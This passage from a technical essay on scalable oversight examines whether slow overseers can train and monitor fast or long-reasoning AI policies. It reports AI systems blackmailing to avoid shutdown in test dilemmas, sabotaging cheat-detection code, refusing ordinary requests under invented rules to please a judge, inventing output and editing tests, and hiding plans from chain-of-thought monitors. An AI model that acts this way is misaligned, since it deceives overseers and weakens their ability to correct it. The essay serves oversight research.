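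Continued training also brings the slow overseer back into the deployed system, which training-only oversight was supposed to avoid. A company may accept having every action evaluated in its own research, but not across ten billion customer queries. Evaluating only a small random sample of queries would avoid most of the extra computation, but training would then respond to mistakes far more slowly, so sampling would suit only very low-stakes uses.

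### Experiments on whether alignment carries over

Christiano and colleagues trained a fast model on a decomposed system's answers, but they measured accuracy on puzzles, where honesty and motives don't arise. The evidence about alignment comes from experiments without a decomposed overseer, so it applies here only by analogy.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

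| Additional training examples | Size in tokens | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
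| The same advice without a final rewriting step | about 3 million | 19% |

Examples of good behavior alone did little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Giving the reasons for the behavior helped much more. The advice examples worked about as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the AI only discussed it. They also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit. The audit result matters because training on dilemmas like those in the tests can improve the test score without improving behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

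The researchers produced the advice through a process that resembled a small round of amplification. They split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into sections and used these to generate dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and improved each question, answered it, then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer. The researchers then trained the same model to give the rewritten answers directly. Its slower, more careful work therefore improved its fast behavior, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. Without the rewriting step, most of the benefit disappeared. However, the process didn't use a tree of subquestions, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would last for a hundred rounds.

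The researchers tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning. A smaller model first trained on documents about the constitution kept its advantage through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round rewarded harmless behavior, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the earlier training. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

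Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Models may also recognize when they are being tested. When Lindsey's team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being evaluated, the model's misalignment score on one evaluation rose from 0% to 8%.

Anthropic's November 2025 work on reward hacking connects Dai's accidental exploits with the problem of motives. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways nobody had rewarded. Asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After safety training on ordinary chats, it behaved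 well in chats but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there largely prevented the wider misbehavior. The rewards came from automatic tests, but a decomposed overseer with an exploitable flaw could plausibly have the same effect. If so, an overseer's mistakes about one kind of report could damage the policy's behavior on other tasks.

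Distillation can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a second model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly vanished when the two models didn't start from the same base model.

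Amplification meets that condition because X learns from answers that copies of X helped write. A hidden trait in X could therefore persist through rounds of training even if the overseer checked every line of every answer. Training X only on grades should make this less likely, since X would learn from its own reports rather than the overseer's. But it would also give X more chances to find the overseer's mistakes.

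## What changes when the policy also thinks for a long time

Early proposals for a slow overseer assumed that the policy would answer immediately. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the model X answered without writing out any reasoning, so an overseer that called X several times had an obvious advantage. A reasoning model, however, may write hundreds of pages of notes before it starts on the climate report. An overseer with a budget meant for judging quick answers will have spent far less time on the question than the policy.

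### How the ratio shrinks

Inference-time scaling means using more computation on each answer, usually by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord compared a Claude reasoning model with the earlier model it was probably trained from. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model's accuracy was 34 percentage points higher. Six of those points came from using the same number of tokens better, and the other 28 came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long, which makes every answer about 30 times as expensive. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

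*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* puts a typical answer from a GPT-4-level model at about 1,000 tokens. It also describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Suppose a policy answers in 1,000 tokens, and an overseer running a model of the same size has 100 times the policy's budget.

| Tokens the policy uses per answer | Overseer's share with a fixed budget of 100,000 tokens | Tokens the overseer needs to keep a hundredfold advantage |
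|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 times the policy's | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 3.3 times | 3 million |
| 1 million | one tenth | 100 million |
| 10 million | one hundredth | 1 billion |

Ord found that accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens grows by a constant factor. If judging improves in the same way, the overseer's advantage over the policy is roughly

h + b log₁₀ K,

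where K is the ratio of the overseer's computation to the policy's, b is the gain from a tenfold increase, and h is the head start the overseer gets because checking is easier than writing. At K = 100, the extra computation is worth 2b. If the policy then thinks a thousand times longer and the overseer's budget stays the same, K falls to 0.1 and the extra 2b becomes a deficit of b. The overseer stays ahead only if its head start is larger than that. On Ord's mathematics problems, b was about 19 percentage points.

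The formula is too simple, because neither the policy nor the overseer improves forever. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance leveled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. A policy that has reached that point gains little from thinking longer, so the overseer has a chance to catch up.

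If a company keeps K at 100, judging one million reports still adds only 1% to the cost of each report, provided it sells ten billion. But long thinking raises the cost of writing a report from ten cents to $100, so far fewer people will buy one. If the company sells only ten million, judging adds ten times the writing cost to each report. The training bill would also reach $10 billion. Long thinking makes it harder to spread the cost of oversight over many customers, which the original bargain depended on.

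A small K doesn't by itself make oversight fail, because the overseer doesn't have to repeat the policy's work. If the policy reads 300 studies and cites 40, the overseer can check the 40 citations however long the policy spent choosing them. The overseer has more trouble checking whether the policy had good reasons to drop the other 260. Longer thinking adds many decisions like these, which don't appear in the report.

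Thinking for longer also gives the policy more chances to find an output that the overseer will wrongly rate highly. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a misleading comparison that the overseer would miss. A policy that writes a single draft will rarely submit one of these, but a policy that writes three thousand and submits the one it predicts will score highest will have about three to choose from.

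Some of the growth in computation comes from models taking on larger tasks, as *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, points out. The amount of thinking a given task needs also falls over time. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. An overseer's budget that is too small this year may be enough for the same task next year, though by then developers will want to train on harder tasks.

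### Giving the overseer more time

The overseer can also think for longer. If each of its calls uses as much reasoning as the policy does, the ratio of the overseer's computation to the policy's doesn't fall. Whether this preserves the overseer's advantage depends on how much judging improves with extra computation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested this at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their reward model first writes criteria suited to the question, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The researchers run it several times, getting different criteria each time, and add up the scores. They also trained a second model to recognize poor critiques, and counted only the scores from the better half. The table gives the average result across several tests of how well reward models judge answers.

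| Judgments per question | All scores added | Only the better half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

On one of these tests, 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter model were about as good as one from a model with 671 billion parameters, but most of the improvement came from the first eight judgments. Over the whole range, a tenfold increase in computation added two or three points, compared with 19 points for the policy in Ord's mathematics example. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but an overseer of general writing may need to increase its computation faster than the policy does to keep up.

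How an overseer spends its computation also matters. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares evaluators that reason with evaluators that score directly, each choosing the best of several answers. Reasoning evaluators choosing from eight answers did as well as or better than direct evaluators choosing from 64, and the whole procedure used less computation. The same model also judged reasoning more accurately when it looked at each step separately than when it looked at all the steps at once, which modestly supports decomposed evaluation.

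In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used extra computation to improve the overseer itself. They trained a verifier to find flaws in written mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, to match mathematicians' scores. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore also trained it to check critiques, and rewarded it for finding real flaws. They then trained a proof-writing model against the verifier.

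As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and people took longer to label them. The researchers replaced this labeling with the following procedure:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. Several further checks decide whether each reported flaw is real, by majority vote.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses hold up, the proof gets their score.
4. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof counts as correct.
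5. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

These labels then trained the next verifier. In the last two rounds the procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or it ran out of attempts.

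Repeated checking works well when the verifier can find a flaw at least occasionally. If one analysis catches a certain flaw 5% of the time, 64 independent analyses will catch it 96% of the time. But if one analysis catches it only 0.1% of the time, 64 will catch it about 6% of the time, and the procedure will probably label the proof correct. The next verifier then learns to accept that kind of flaw. Extra computation can't make up for an ability the verifier lacks, which is a problem with obfuscated arguments because nobody knows how to find their flaws.

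The experiment also showed that a model that can write long proofs may be bad at judging them. When Shao and colleagues asked an early proof-writing model to evaluate its own proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The researchers had to reward honest self-criticism separately.

### When reasoning makes a better judge

Reasoning helps judges on some tasks much more than on others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same small models as judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and programming, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on questions about safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes did harm, partly because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The largest gains came in subjects where automatic checks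 are often available anyway, which is unfortunate for the overseer of a climate report.

A similar pattern appears when models judge AI agents that operate computers. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that the judges mostly improved with more reasoning, although they sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. But two of the three models tested became worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because longer reasoning made them too optimistic.

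These studies measure how well a judge grades a fixed set of answers. In training, the policy also adapts to the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this adaptation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a strong open model as the "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and used these smaller judges to train policies. The gold-standard judge then scored the trained policies' answers.

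| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect) | What happened to the policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, given criteria for each question | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion parameters, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Fell in the more severe cases of reward hacking |
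| 8 billion parameters, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| 8 billion parameters, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it, and using a larger judge only delayed this. The judge with written criteria agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the best reasoning judge in the table, yet the policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit it during training.

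When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy trained with a reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores, so the reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem. On a separate benchmark with a different judge, the same small policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above several leading models of 2025.

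This result is worrying because the setup resembled the original proposal, in which slow evaluation is used to train a fast model. The policies answered directly, while the best judges reasoned for about 1,000 tokens first. The judges also needed to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning produced policies that failed in the same way as policies trained with judges that didn't reason. The better judges may have learned the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its skill. More reasoning may have shifted the policies from exploiting the small judge's mistakes to exploiting mistakes that both judges shared.

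*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a case in which an overseer did worse when it reasoned first. The researchers added this overseer, called an "observer", to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's network but has its own role in the conversation, where it answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. They trained it first on examples, then by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's actual behavior.

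The tests of the observer covered five kinds of misbehavior: agreeing with users to please them, lying under pressure, cheating on programming tests, making false claims such as pretending to have run code, and letting values distort factual estimates. Its score was the probability that it rated a random case of misbehavior as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer scored 0.907 when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it scored 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 afterwards, still below 0.907 even though its reasoning had grown from about 600 to 1,700 tokens.

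The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions were measured differently. Without reasoning, the researchers could read the exact probability the network gave to each answer. After reasoning, the observer had to state a single percentage, a much coarser measure. The researchers think this difference explains most of the drop. But monitoring by an outside model scored about the same either way, 0.828 without reasoning and 0.822 with it, so the format may not be the whole explanation. The assistant also answered without reasoning in these tests, so they don't show how well the observer would follow an assistant that had thought for a long time.

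The observer's main advantage was access to the assistant's computation. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without the assistant's network, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. An overseer with such access might not need to think for as many tokens as the policy does. However, the researchers advise against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The observer is therefore more useful for monitoring a policy than for training one.

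### Reasoning models as amplification and distillation

A policy that thinks for a long time may itself be a slow system that developers can turn into a fast one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord describes how developers might use long reasoning to amplify a model's abilities, distill the resulting answers into a new model that gives them immediately, and then repeat the process from that model.

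The pseudonymous writer gwern made a similar suggestion in a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025). Gwern thought much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to produce training data for its successors. When o1 eventually reached the right answer, developers could remove the dead ends and train the next model on a clean solution. Customers might then use cheap models distilled from expensive ones they never saw.

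Both writers compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that shows how much a fast model can learn. With search, its final version had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, the version without search would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games.

Ord's later figures suggest that language models had absorbed less by early 2025. At a fixed number of tokens, reinforcement learning supplied only 6 of the 34 points gained in mathematics, and the rest required thinking longer on every question. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that newer models can do much more without written reasoning, so this part of the loop may have improved. Ord was also unsure that the whole cycle would work for language models, since it might level off quickly or need ever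 larger models.

This loop resembles Christiano's scheme but leaves out the person guiding the decomposition, on whom his safety argument depends. A reasoning model chooses its own steps, and training keeps those that lead to a result that passes an external check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. The model gets better at passing the check, but there is no answer key for questions like how much convenience in a transit system is worth a higher fare.

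The need for an external check also limits where the loop can run. A reader commenting on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the post gwern was replying to, asked where the feedback would come from on tasks like summarizing a book. Without a reliable check, a model might think for longer and produce a worse answer than its first guess. Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping only those that score well for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. But someone or something has to score the essays, and a decomposed overseer could do this in place of an answer key.

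DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to Christiano's idea because it also amplifies the overseer. Many analyses and checks form a slow verifier, and the next verifier learns to reach the same verdict in a single analysis. People supplied the grading standards and the first labels but didn't guide each later judgment. This is probably the best evidence that an overseer can improve along with a policy, at least where experts agree on what counts as an error.

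### The chain of thought as evidence

A policy that thinks at length also gives the overseer more to read. If its notes include "this large study contradicts the ranking, so leave it out," the overseer can learn from that line what it might otherwise take a week to discover. This can make up for some of the lost computation, because the overseer can follow the policy's search without repeating it.

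Such notes are useful only if the policy can't easily control what they reveal. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task included an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They complied less often when they reasoned for longer, and one model's compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Obeying an odd instruction is different from hiding a plan, but the results suggest that deliberate concealment was also difficult for these models.

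Training could remove this protection even if the policy never deliberately conceals anything. Suppose leaving out contrary studies raises a report's score by a, and the developer subtracts a penalty p whenever the overseer sees the policy planning to leave them out.

| What the policy does | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Includes the contrary studies | 0 |
| Leaves them out and writes down why | a − p |
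| Leaves them out and writes nothing about it | a |

However large the penalty, the policy earns the most reward by omitting the studies without writing down why. Training may still teach it to include them, especially if it can't plan the omission without writing it down. But hiding the reason is easier for a policy that can do more reasoning without writing.

The overseer's evidence then loses most of its value. If 10% of reports omit contrary studies and the policy's notes reveal this in 80% of those cases, notes that show no omission lower the chance of one from 10% to about 2%. If training reduces the 80% to 5%, such notes lower the chance only to 9.5%, so the overseer learns little from reading them.

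OpenAI has committed not to put direct optimization pressure on the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. This conflicts with the company's earlier work on process supervision, because grading a chain of thought makes it a less trustworthy record of what the policy would otherwise have written. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't solve the problem either. The post that prompted gwern's comment at first described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as supervision of the process. Its author later withdrew that description and concluded that more such training would be bad for safety.

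Developers can avoid some of the conflict by asking for a separate explanation with each report. The overseer can grade the explanation and demand evidence for every step, while the chain of thought stays out of the reward. The explanation may leave out the policy's real reasons, so somebody still has to compare it with the chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research recommends that companies measure how difficult a task their models can do without written reasoning. This gives a lower bound on how much thinking a model could do without it appearing in the chain of thought.

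The notes can still guide improvements to the overseer. If a sample shows the policy planning to omit contrary studies, developers can add a branch to the evaluation tree that searches for missing studies and penalizes the report for leaving them out. The policy then gains nothing by hiding its plan, provided the new branch can find the studies. But if developers keep changing the training until the notes look clean, they still put some indirect pressure on the notes, and may end up choosing a policy that has merely stopped writing its plans down.

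## The cost of evaluating very long work

A policy's notes can help the overseer find a bad decision, but the overseer still has to read them, along with the searches, commands and edits the policy made while producing its report. These trajectories are quickly getting longer. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

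The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Working hours also don't convert consistently into steps, since one step may be a trivial command or a whole afternoon's analysis. But if steps grow in proportion to hours, the number of steps in the longest trajectories will grow about tenfold each year.

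### Steps and pairs of steps

Suppose a trajectory has n steps and checking one step by itself takes a units of effort, so checking them all takes na units. Checking steps separately is enough for questions like "Does the cited study contain this figure?", whose answers don't depend on what the policy did elsewhere.

Other mistakes appear only when someone compares two parts of the work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 trajectories of agents writing software, operating computers and analyzing scientific data. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. Freeing space was sensible, and the finished project passed its tests, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. An overseer can recognize the mistake only if it connects the deletion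 with evidence of what the directory contained.

If any two steps might interact like this, the overseer has n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare, at a cost of b each. It also has to combine the verdicts. If each combining judgment turns ten verdicts into one, at a cost of m, the tree needs about (n−1)/9 of them. The total is

an + bn(n−1)/2 + m(n−1)/9.

Evaluating a trajectory of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 single checks, 499,500 comparisons and 111 combining judgments. With 10,000 steps, the single checks and combining judgments grow about tenfold, while the comparisons grow about a hundredfold, to about 50 million. Combining adds little waiting time because judgments at the same level can run in parallel. It takes three rounds for 1,000 steps and four for 10,000.

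Most pairs of steps are unrelated. If each of the n steps depends on at most d earlier ones, and the overseer knows which, it needs at most dn comparisons, so the number of comparisons again grows linearly with n. Citations and software dependencies provide some of this information. But nothing marked the deleted directory as important to the agent's task, and an overseer that wrongly guesses that two steps are unrelated will skip a comparison it needed.

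Checking only individual steps would probably miss many failures. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs. These runs failed gradually, through choices that might each pass a separate check.

### What length does to a training run

The compute a policy uses grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, n. Checking each step alone therefore takes a fixed multiple of the compute used to produce the trajectory, while comparing every pair of steps takes a multiple that grows with n. Suppose checking a step takes as much compute as producing it, comparing two steps takes a hundredth as much, and combining the results takes none.

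| Steps in the trajectory | Pairs of steps | Overseer's cost if it checks only single steps | Overseer's cost if it also compares every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 times the policy's | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 times | 6 times |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 1 times | 51 times |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 1 times | 501 times |

A developer with enough customers can spread the cost of evaluation over their queries, but still needs the computing power during training. Every attempt at a task, or rollout, needs a reward, so an overseer that uses K times as much computation as a rollout multiplies the computation for that training run by 1 + K.

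The cost of evaluation hardly mattered when a rollout was one paragraph. If a rollout replaces days of skilled work and costs, say, $10, a million rollouts cost $10 million, and judging them all at K = 51 costs another $510 million. A competitor that trains on nearly free automatic tests could run 52 times as many rollouts on the same number of chips. The developer with the slow overseer would have to judge only a sample, make K much smaller, or train the model far more effectively with each judgment.

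### False alarms

Ought's rule that every step must pass becomes much harsher on a long trajectory. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, independently of the others, a sound trajectory passes every check with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If each check has a false alarm rate of f = 0.1%, a sound trajectory of 1,000 steps passes about 37% of the time. At f = 1%, it passes about 0.004% of the time, so the policy would almost never earn a reward, however well it worked. For 90% of sound trajectories to pass, f has to be about 0.01%. Comparing every pair of steps makes this much worse, because 1,000 steps form about half a million pairs, which would produce about 500 false alarms even at f = 0.1%.

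A second check greatly reduces false rejections with little extra work. If the overseer rejects a step only when a second, independent check agrees, a false rejection rate f of 1% falls to 0.01%. The overseer rechecks only the steps that fail the first time, so a sound trajectory of 1,000 steps needs only about ten second checks. But if each check catches a real mistake 80% of the time, both will catch it only 64% of the time. Two calls to the same model may also make the same error, in which case the second adds little.

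Requiring every step to pass can also make the policy less likely to learn to fix its mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. An all-or-nothing rule would give these runs no reward, so training would not reinforce going back to correct an error.

Rahman and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they trained Scout, a small model that labels each step of a trajectory as correct or incorrect. Rewarding Scout only when every label was right gave it almost nothing to learn from. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps would have let it earn half the reward by calling every step correct. They instead multiplied the two accuracies, so that giving every step the same label earned zero, and added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole trajectory. An overseer could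 also give a policy graded scores, but it would then have to decide how serious each mistake was, and the policy might learn to exploit those decisions too.

### Reading summaries in place of the record

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic summarized long records in stages to look for abuse after it let Claude operate computers. Each interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model first summarizes it in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. Another model call then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they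 read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Summaries reduce the computation needed to compare steps. Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. The summarizer reads all 30 million tokens once. If each summary is 300 tokens, the next call reads only 90,000 tokens and can look for connections among all 300 interactions at once. Anthropic wanted this ability because some abuse is invisible in a single interaction. One request to click a button on a website might be a routine software test, but hundreds of them might be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

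Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These results are good for monitoring, where a user who runs a fraud will usually leave evidence in many interactions, but less reassuring for an overseer that has to find one bad step. At these rates, about 12 of 300 summaries would be too inaccurate and 6 too incomplete. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences. In practice the team found them highly reliable, but it normally checked the underlying interactions only when a report looked worrying, so it could have missed mistakes in the other reports.

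A summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. "The agent freed disk space by deleting a large directory" is accurate and, by most standards, complete, but the next reader can't see the problem unless another summary mentions that the directory held an experiment. A summary of the research for a climate report could say that the agent "selected the most relevant studies" and omit its reason for excluding one. Summaries also commonly drop the hedges from a conclusion. If the reward depended on summaries, training could favor trajectories that read well in summary.

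### Reviewing the records of training

Anthropic has since used repeated summarization to review training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes from thousands of environments in the final phase of training. Tools built on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, summarized the transcripts and picked out common behaviors and rare but notable ones. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Overall, Anthropic automatically screened 15% of its reinforcement learning transcripts.

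The review found no clear evidence of unexpected, coherent goals. The clearest worrying pattern was overconfidence. In one episode, the model guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube, then told the user that it had matched the lines on the faces. More rarely, it gave an answer that differed from its conclusion. When asked to score how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning and then answered 0.82. It also often made code changes that nobody had requested, and in some episodes it invented program output or edited tests to make them pass.

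Noticing the change from 0.85 to 0.82 required comparing the model's reasoning with its answer, so the review process evidently preserved some fine detail. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many similar cases the process missed. The review also took place after the episodes had been scored. Researchers learned from it what to look for in the finished model, which is much easier than assigning a reliable reward to each of 1.5 million episodes.

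Anthropic also had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal company records. Mythos 5 found the draft honest but noted that it omitted early measurements suggesting that Claude Opus 5, when directing other agents, can pass their claims to users without verifying them. This habit would be a serious weakness in an overseer that combines hundreds of verdicts from other model calls.

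For some questions, a fast filter can replace most of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real systems because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

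Claude therefore had to review only 1.9% of the transcripts. If the scan cost a thousandth as much as a proper review, the whole search cost about 2% of what reviewing everything would have. But the filter worked because internet access leaves recognizable text behind. When Rahman and colleagues searched their agents' trajectories for suspicious patterns of text, the search missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions they eventually identified. Such a search could also miss a report that misleads by leaving out a study, because the report may contain no suspicious text.

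### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues tested how well models read long records by having people mark the first mistake in agents' runs, then asking six leading models to find it. Two annotators working separately mostly agreed on the location, so the task has a reasonably clear answer. The best results for finding the exact step were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, which average about 30 steps. On scientific analyses, which average 10 steps, the best model found it 63.2% of the time.

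The runs differ in subject as well as length, but Rahman and colleagues report that errors were also largest on the longest runs within each subject. Other benchmarks show a similar decline. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests methods for finding the step critical to a failure. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge individual steps and find the first error when agents use tools.

| Test | Shorter trajectories | Longer trajectories |
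|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, best model, exact first mistake | 63.2% | 26.8% to 32.3% |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, existing methods, critical step | 35% to 50% | Below 15% |
| *AgentProcessBench*, first error | – | 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter |
| *AgentProcessBench*, individual steps | – | 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter |

Greater length hurt performance less when judging individual steps than when finding the first error, which gives some support to splitting up the evaluation. The new method in *TRAJDEBUG* gives some support too. It narrows down the candidate steps before choosing among them, and its accuracy stayed above 20% on the longest trajectories, though that is still poor.

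A mistake may also occur far from any visible sign of it. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed trajectories. The step that caused the failure came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method found that step 13.2% of the time, and their new method found it 24.1% of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' software and computer-use data, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct, so an overseer that read only the ending would usually see nothing wrong.

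An overseer may only need to know that a run failed, not where. The six models appeared much better at detecting failed runs than at locating the mistakes, but on computer use and software the best model scored only about two points higher than flagging every run would have. The score, F1, combines the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake with the share of runs containing a mistake that the model flags. Three quarters of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so flagging every run would have scored about 86 out of 100, and the best model scored 88.2. On software, flagging every run would have scored about 68, and the best model scored 69.9. The best model did far better than this simple rule only on the short scientific runs, where it scored about 80 and the rule would have scored about 54.

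Despite the high scores, false alarms were common. GPT-5.5's results imply that it flagged about 55% of the correct software runs and 80% of the correct computer-use runs, so a policy trained on its verdicts would lose reward for much of its good work. The formula for false alarms would predict these rates, on runs of this length, if a judge wrongly rejected each step 3% to 5% of the time, far above the 0.01% that a trajectory of 1,000 steps requires. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms on software but missed about two thirds of the failures, so training on its verdicts would reward most of a policy's bad work.

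Specialized training can make the overseer better while using less compute. Scout has only 4 billion parameters, but after training on about 1,900 labeled trajectories it located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, even in scientific work, which its training had not included. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. A small evaluator like this would keep K low even for long trajectories. But Rahman and colleagues used Scout only to choose among finished attempts, so they didn't test whether a policy trained against it would learn to exploit its errors.

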